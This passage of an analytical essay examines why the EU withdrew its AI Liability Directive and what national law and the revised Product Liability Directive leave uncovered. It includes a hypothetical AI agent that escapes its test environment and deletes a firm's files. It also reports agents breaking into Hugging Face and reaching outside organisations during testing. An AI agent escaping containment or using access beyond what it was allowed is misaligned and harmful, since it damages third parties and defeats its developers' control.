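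Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access* counts 492 Commission meetings on digital policy, including the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and lists only three NGOs among the 20 organisations with the most meetings. This shows that companies have much better access than their critics, but not what the companies said about liability. A count of meetings about the directive itself would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published one.

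The most specific record is a request for documents that Olivier Hoedeman, of Corporate Europe Observatory, sent to the Commission's justice department in May 2025. He listed 17 meetings between technology companies or their associations and McGrath's private office from 29 January to 30 April. None had AI liability as a stated subject. The most common subject, in nine meetings, was the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law.

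Only two of the meetings took place before the day of the announcement, both on 29 January. IBM's was about AI, data protection and the Digital Fairness Act, and Meta's was about competitiveness and its priorities for the year. Amazon met the office on the day of the announcement, 11 February, about "key consumer protection files". The descriptions are only a few words long, so any of these conversations could have included the directive. But the list does not support the claim that companies repeatedly visited McGrath's office to have the directive withdrawn.

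The Commission missed its own deadlines for answering Hoedeman and eventually released 19 files, of which 18 have "redacted" in their names. Three of the names mention a company or association: Apple, Microsoft and the technology trade group DigitalEurope. All the meetings on Hoedeman's list with these three took place after the announcement.

McGrath's office may also have been the wrong place to look. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see EU’s AI liability law dropped*, reported on the day of the announcement that Virkkunen had "strongly pushed" for the withdrawal, while McGrath, who was responsible for the directive, was "not fully invested" in defending it. If so, the records of Virkkunen's office matter more. The report also suggests that the withdrawal could have happened without lobbying, because Virkkunen wanted fewer rules and McGrath did not much care about keeping the directive.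 But that would not explain why she chose this proposal.

There is better evidence that lobbyists reached members of Parliament. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said in the committee debate of 28 January that she had met many stakeholders, many of whom wanted the proposal withdrawn. According to Agence Europe, she passed on their argument that current law already covered every known case. She herself called the directive "profoundly unnecessary", and the meetings may have persuaded her of this or only confirmed her opinion. She had no formal say over what the Commission withdrew.

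### The Paris summit

Some critics thought the pressure came from Washington. The Commission announced the withdrawal at the end of the AI Action Summit, an international meeting held in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Vance had warned in his speech there that "excessive regulation" could kill AI innovation. He wanted international rules that "foster creation" and urged Europeans to be optimistic about AI, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. None of the passages ITPro quotes mentions liability.

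Vance's speech itself is unlikely to have changed the outcome. He spoke on the day the Commission adopted its work programme, so the Commission would have had to rewrite its list within hours. More plausibly, the Commission knew what the new US administration thought and wanted to please it. Datta and Hartmann take this view in a report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission withdraws AI liability directive following criticism from US vice president*, interpreting the withdrawal as a way to look open to investment and show goodwill to Washington. ITPro similarly calls it pragmatic rather than reactive, because Vance's views surprised nobody. Both are journalists' interpretations and do not rest on a Commission document.

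Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also said at the summit that the EU had to "cut red tape", according to IAPP. *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Virkkunen denied that the Trump administration had caused the withdrawal. She would probably have denied it whether or not it was true. Voss had blamed industry, so her denial does not address his charge. The reason she gave, a wish to reduce bureaucracy, was very close to what the twelve associations had asked for two weeks earlier.

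### Did lobbying cause the decision?

Lobbying caused the withdrawal only if the Commission would otherwise have kept the proposal, at least for longer. Industry getting what it asked for does not prove this, because the Commission may already have wanted the same thing. The coalition wrote about simplification and competitiveness because the Commission had already made them its priorities, so the Commission's use of those words in February does not show that it got them from lobbyists.

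The order of events helps a little:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 17 October 2024 | The Council circulates the governments' objections |
| 31 October 2024 | Insurers ask for withdrawal |
| 11 November 2024 | Government experts criticise the directive in the Council |
| 21 January 2025 | Zenner publishes Voss's timetable |
| 29 January 2025 | Twelve associations ask for withdrawal; IBM and Meta meet McGrath's office |
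| 3 February 2025 | Voss opens his consultation |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks in Paris; Amazon meets McGrath's office; the Commission announces the withdrawal |

The governments objected before either public request for withdrawal was made. That counts against Voss's explanation, although companies may have lobbied national ministries earlier without leaving a public record. When CCIA Europe welcomed the withdrawal, it credited the concerns of industry, several member states and members of Parliament. Lobbying may have contributed to the lack of agreement, in which case the two explanations are compatible.

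The events of January lend more support to Voss's charge. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Timeline of EU’s AI Liability Directive takes shape*, wrote on 21 January that opposition from a French-led coalition had stalled the directive in the Council, but that Voss's plan might give it new momentum. The twelve associations published their request eight days later. If the directive had been certain to fail, they would have had less reason to campaign against it. And if the Commission added the directive to its list only at the last moment, something probably changed in those weeks. But the industry campaign, the hostile committee debate and the approach of the Paris summit all fell within the same fortnight, so the timing does not show which of them, if any, influenced the Commission.

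Internal Commission documents could help show whether lobbying led to the withdrawal. If a draft work programme from early January already listed the directive for withdrawal, that would suggest the coalition had asked for something the Commission was going to do anyway. Voss would have a much stronger case if an early draft left the directive off the list and a later note from Virkkunen's office recommended withdrawal, citing industry's requests. It would also help to know whether France or another government privately asked the Commission to drop the directive.

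Even Corporate Europe Observatory, which has every reason to look for lobbying, makes a broader claim than Voss. Its investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, calls the directive an "early casualty" of the Commission's deregulatory drive. The investigation used lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, but these concern the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a separate set of rules. After the withdrawal, CCIA Europe was still complaining about how many digital laws the Commission planned, so industry did not get everything it wanted.

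On this evidence, industry pressure probably made the withdrawal easier and may have affected its timing. It is much less clear that the Commission would have kept the directive without that pressure, given the opposition in the Council. The public record does not support a word as strong as Voss's "likely".

Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, asked the Commission for its documents on the withdrawal of both the AI Liability Directive and the proposed patents regulation, and announced a lawsuit in July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Tiemo Wölken takes European Commission to court over withdrawal of ‘AILD’ Directive*. Euronews (2025) reports that his requests had gone unanswered, and that he linked the withdrawal to a meeting between von der Leyen and Vance at the summit. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit challenging European Commission's withdrawal of proposal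 for regulation* lists his case as pending in November 2025 but describes it as being about the patents proposal, so he might win without obtaining the papers on AI liability.

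## What legal studies and recent cases show about liability without the directive

Since the withdrawal, people harmed by AI in the EU must rely on national law and the revised Product Liability Directive. Liability compensates them, unlike the AI Act's fines, as Brando Benifei pointed out in an interview cited by Soares.

Liability can also make companies take care where no rule applies. A regulator has to anticipate a danger before writing a rule about it, whereas a company that pays for the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers itself. Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, takes this argument from the economist Steven Shavell and adds that liability lets companies choose the most efficient precaution instead of one the law prescribes.

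Suppose a developer can spend €10,000 on a precaution that lowers the chance of a €1 million accident by two percentage points. On average the precaution prevents €20,000 of harm, so a developer that has to pay for accidents saves money by taking it. But if only one victim in four could prove a claim, the expected saving would fall to €5,000, and the developer would save money by skipping the precaution. The same would be true if every victim could prove a claim but the developer had only €200,000, since it could not pay out more than that. Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem of developers being unable to pay, but neither the revised Product Liability Directive nor the withdrawn directive required it.

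The evidence that liability makes products safer is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, found no evidence that the EU's original product liability rules of 1985 had made manufacturers invest more in safety. It gave more credit to safety laws and to companies' concern for their reputation. Nannini cites research by Galasso and Luo which found that lawsuits over medical devices can lead firms to develop safer ones, though firms also introduce fewer devices of some kinds. Both findings could be right. Bertolini also notes that few victims sued under the 1985 rules and even fewer won, so the rules probably gave companies little reason to invest more in safety.

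### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by software updates, or by a lack of updates needed for safety, while the product is under its control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer.

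Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work

That leaves out much of the harm people associate with AI. The European Law Institute's legal analysis *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) points out that discrimination and manipulation will often not count as damage. Neither will a purely financial loss, such as money lost through flawed investment software.

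These rules cover products but not services, and it is also unclear which of the two an AI company provides. The European Law Institute suggests asking who is using the software. If a hospital uses a cancer-detection system that misses a tumour, the system's developer has supplied a product, but the hospital has provided a service. A companion chatbot would be a product, because the customer decides when to use it and what to type. American courts are already hearing such cases. A Los Angeles jury recently found Meta and YouTube liable for harm that the design of their platforms caused to a user, and the parents of a boy who died by suicide are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's role in his death. The institute expects similar lawsuits in Europe, where the Court of Justice will have to decide whether the institute's test is right.

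Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but they get help similar to what the withdrawn directive offered. Once they have sued and shown that their claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. This disclosure rule covers all products, not just high-risk AI, but gives claimants no new right to see evidence before suing. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must presume the causal link if the damage is typical of the defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

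Bertolini expects courts to vary widely in how they apply the rule on excessive difficulty. A generous judge could hold a manufacturer liable on little more than proof of damage, while a cautious one could dismiss a claim based on the same facts. Bertolini also warns that manufacturers could overwhelm claimants with documents. The new rules partly address this by letting courts require evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

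The rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on 9 December under neither the old rules nor the new ones, so the EU corrected it in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the new rules into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey, counted twelve more countries with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. If a country misses the deadline, victims generally cannot rely on the EU text against a private company.

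The EU meant its new product liability rules to be the same everywhere, but national versions already differ. In *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, a survey since updated, Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report that Germany and eight other countries let manufacturers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, while Finland's draft does not. The withdrawn directive would have set only minimum standards, leaving companies with even more national differences to check.

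### A firm's €40,000 loss and a consumer's injury

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself. The agent gets out of its test environment, enters the network of a ten-person design company and deletes files. The company spends €25,000 on repairs and loses €15,000 of business while its systems are down.

Under national fault law, the company can sue, but it has to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the damage. Its own logs may show what the agent did, but not whether the developer had left the agent connected to the internet by mistake or ignored earlier warnings. The French and Swedish governments say their courts can already order disclosure in such cases, but courts elsewhere may be less helpful. National laws also differ on whether deleted files count as damaged property and on when a claimant can be compensated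 for lost business.

The cost might still deter the company from suing. If each side spent €25,000 on lawyers and experts and the loser paid for both, the company would gain €40,000 by winning or lose €50,000 by losing. It would need about a 56% chance of winning to break even on average.

The revised Product Liability Directive would not help, because the claimant is a company. Even a self-employed designer would recover little. The directive might cover a laptop that the designer also used at home, but not the client files on it. The developer could also argue that it had never put the agent on the market or into service.

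That last defence might fail. In *Veedfald*, the Court of Justice held a hospital's owner responsible for a defective fluid that it had made for its own use and never sold. The new rules likewise cover manufacturers that use their own products commercially. The European Law Institute thinks this could extend to software that a company builds for itself, but says that the Court must settle the question. It is also unclear whether a test counts as commercial use. Tests run on servers outside the EU may not be covered, because the rules refer to a product's first use "in the Union".

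The withdrawn directive would have let companies claim for any damage that national law compensates. But it would have done little to help them find out what the developer did wrong, which is the hardest part of this case. It would have given claimants a right to see a company's records only for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent under test would probably not be one. Without a disclosure order to defy, the developer would not have faced a presumption of fault either.

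If the design company had proved that the developer was careless, the court could have presumed that the carelessness led to the agent's behaviour, as long as proving this would otherwise have been excessively difficult. The presumption would have helped the company if the developer claimed that the agent would have escaped from even a well-designed test. But the company would first have had to prove carelessness, which was most of its case.

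A consumer with a physical injury is in a much better position. Suppose a robot lawnmower launched in 2027 runs over its owner's foot, causing €40,000 in treatment costs and lost earnings. The owner can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. If the mower obviously malfunctioned, the court presumes that it was defective. Unlike the claimant in the Dutch government's vacuum-cleaner example, the owner does not need to know whether the software or the steering failed.

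| Law | Company's €40,000 loss | Consumer's €40,000 injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National fault law | Can claim, but must prove what went wrong inside the developer's test | Can claim, but has an easier route |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Cannot claim | Can claim without proving fault; court may presume the defect and the causal link |
| Withdrawn directive | Could have claimed, with no right to the developer's records and fault still to prove | Little extra help against the manufacturer |

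The withdrawal therefore matters most to people and companies outside the product liability rules. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool is probably a better example than the design company, because hiring tools are high-risk and the applicant could have asked for the employer's records under the directive. But the applicant might still have got nothing if a human had made the final decision.

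### What the studies recommend

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee asked for two studies of the directive, and both recommended a different law. In *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (September 2024), Hacker found that the Commission's impact assessment had not explored all the policy options and had cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability. He recommended extending the rules to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software in general, and discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. He also wanted a regulation on software liability instead of a directive on AI. Hacker supported EU action, but his criticism gave opponents of the 2022 text more reason to think that the Commission had not made its case.

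In a July 2025 study, Bertolini compared four options by their relationship to national law, likely efficiency and effect on innovation. Bertolini preferred strict liability for high-risk AI, ideally in a regulation, followed by giving the directive its own fault-based rule for high-risk systems. Bertolini rejected withdrawal because countries would probably make conflicting rules, but thought keeping the directive unchanged would be even worse, because courts would probably go back to familiar national rules and the EU would find it harder to pass a better law later. The committee in charge of the directive had requested the study, but it came out eight days after the Commission approved the withdrawal, too late to influence the decision.

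Under Bertolini's preferred rule, a single company that controls and profits from the AI system would compensate the victim and could then try to recover the money from other firms. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the rule would cover any harm without a cap and leave companies few defences. The design company would no longer have to prove carelessness, but only if lawmakers classed the agent as high-risk.

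Nannini's paper makes the economic case against the withdrawal. Like Voss, Nannini argues that 27 sets of national rules hurt European start-ups most, and adds that large foreign companies can afford the lawyers. This is plausible, but the paper is a conceptual analysis, and its figures come from other areas of law:

- EU data protection law cut companies' profits by an average of 8.1%, according to one study it cites.
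- Clinical trials under the EU's rules on medical devices cost companies between €50,000 and €500,000.
- The cost of complying with tax law doubled between 2014 and 2019, to 1.9% of turnover.

None of these figures measures the cost of differences between national liability laws for AI. The data protection figure is especially unsuitable because it concerns an EU regulation that applies directly in every member state. If anything, it shows that a common EU law can also be expensive.

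The claims about gaps in the law are stronger than the predictions that courts will disagree or that start-ups will suffer, which are informed guesses. Anyone can check the gaps against the text. For example, a company cannot claim under the revised Product Liability Directive. Hacker complained that the Commission's analysis of costs and benefits was thin, which suggests that supporters of the AI Liability Directive did not have good figures either.

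National laws often reach similar results by different routes, which is also a good reply to the warnings about 27 different regimes. Nannini reports an argument by Rimkute that EU law will push courts in the same direction anyway, because national courts must make EU rights effective, including when a company breaks the AI Act. Nannini accepts that this could produce outcomes similar to the directive's, but expects them to be inconsistent. Bertolini likewise thinks general liability law is flexible enough to deal with new kinds of harm, though with less certainty and efficiency. Comparing how courts in several countries decide similar AI cases would be the best way to settle this, but there are still too few cases.

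### The Hugging Face break-in and the calls for a new law

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), by October the Commission was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents had reportedly reached outside organisations during testing. The break-in is much more like the design company's case than the lawnmower case.

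The European Parliament argued about liability again on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She said that if a phone charger explodes in your house, nobody calls it "innovative" and we hold its manufacturer liable.

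The comparison works better for consumers than for Hugging Face. The revised Product Liability Directive will treat a defective AI product that injures somebody at home much like the charger, but it will not treat an attack on a company by an agent under test the same way. Van Sparrentak's demand for rules on testing addresses a real gap, but the law already covers her example.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right who had led work on simplifying the AI Act, replied that the Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Virkkunen had said much the same about autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin the week before. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. It is reasonable to see how well this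 works before adding more rules, but enforcing the Act will not compensate anyone whose systems are damaged.

After the break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to a Politico report cited by Stanciuc. This weakens the claim that Big Tech opposes all forms of liability, although a company may support a new rule because it expects the rule to limit what it has to pay. Whether Altman's idea would help victims depends on what they would have to prove and whether compensation would be capped.

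The withdrawn directive would probably have helped Hugging Face very little. Even on Voss's timetable, it was very unlikely to have applied by that summer. If it had, Hugging Face would have faced the same difficulties as the design company, with no right to see OpenAI's records unless the agents counted as high-risk. The AI Act also exempts most testing before release, so Hugging Face might have had no breach of the Act to cite.

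Bringing back the 2022 text, as Agius Saliba wants, would therefore do little about incidents like this one. Van Sparrentak's idea and Voss's proposed inspection regime fit them better. To help the design company, a new law would have to cover agents that are still being tested, let companies claim compensation, and give victims access to the developer's records even when the system is not high-risk.
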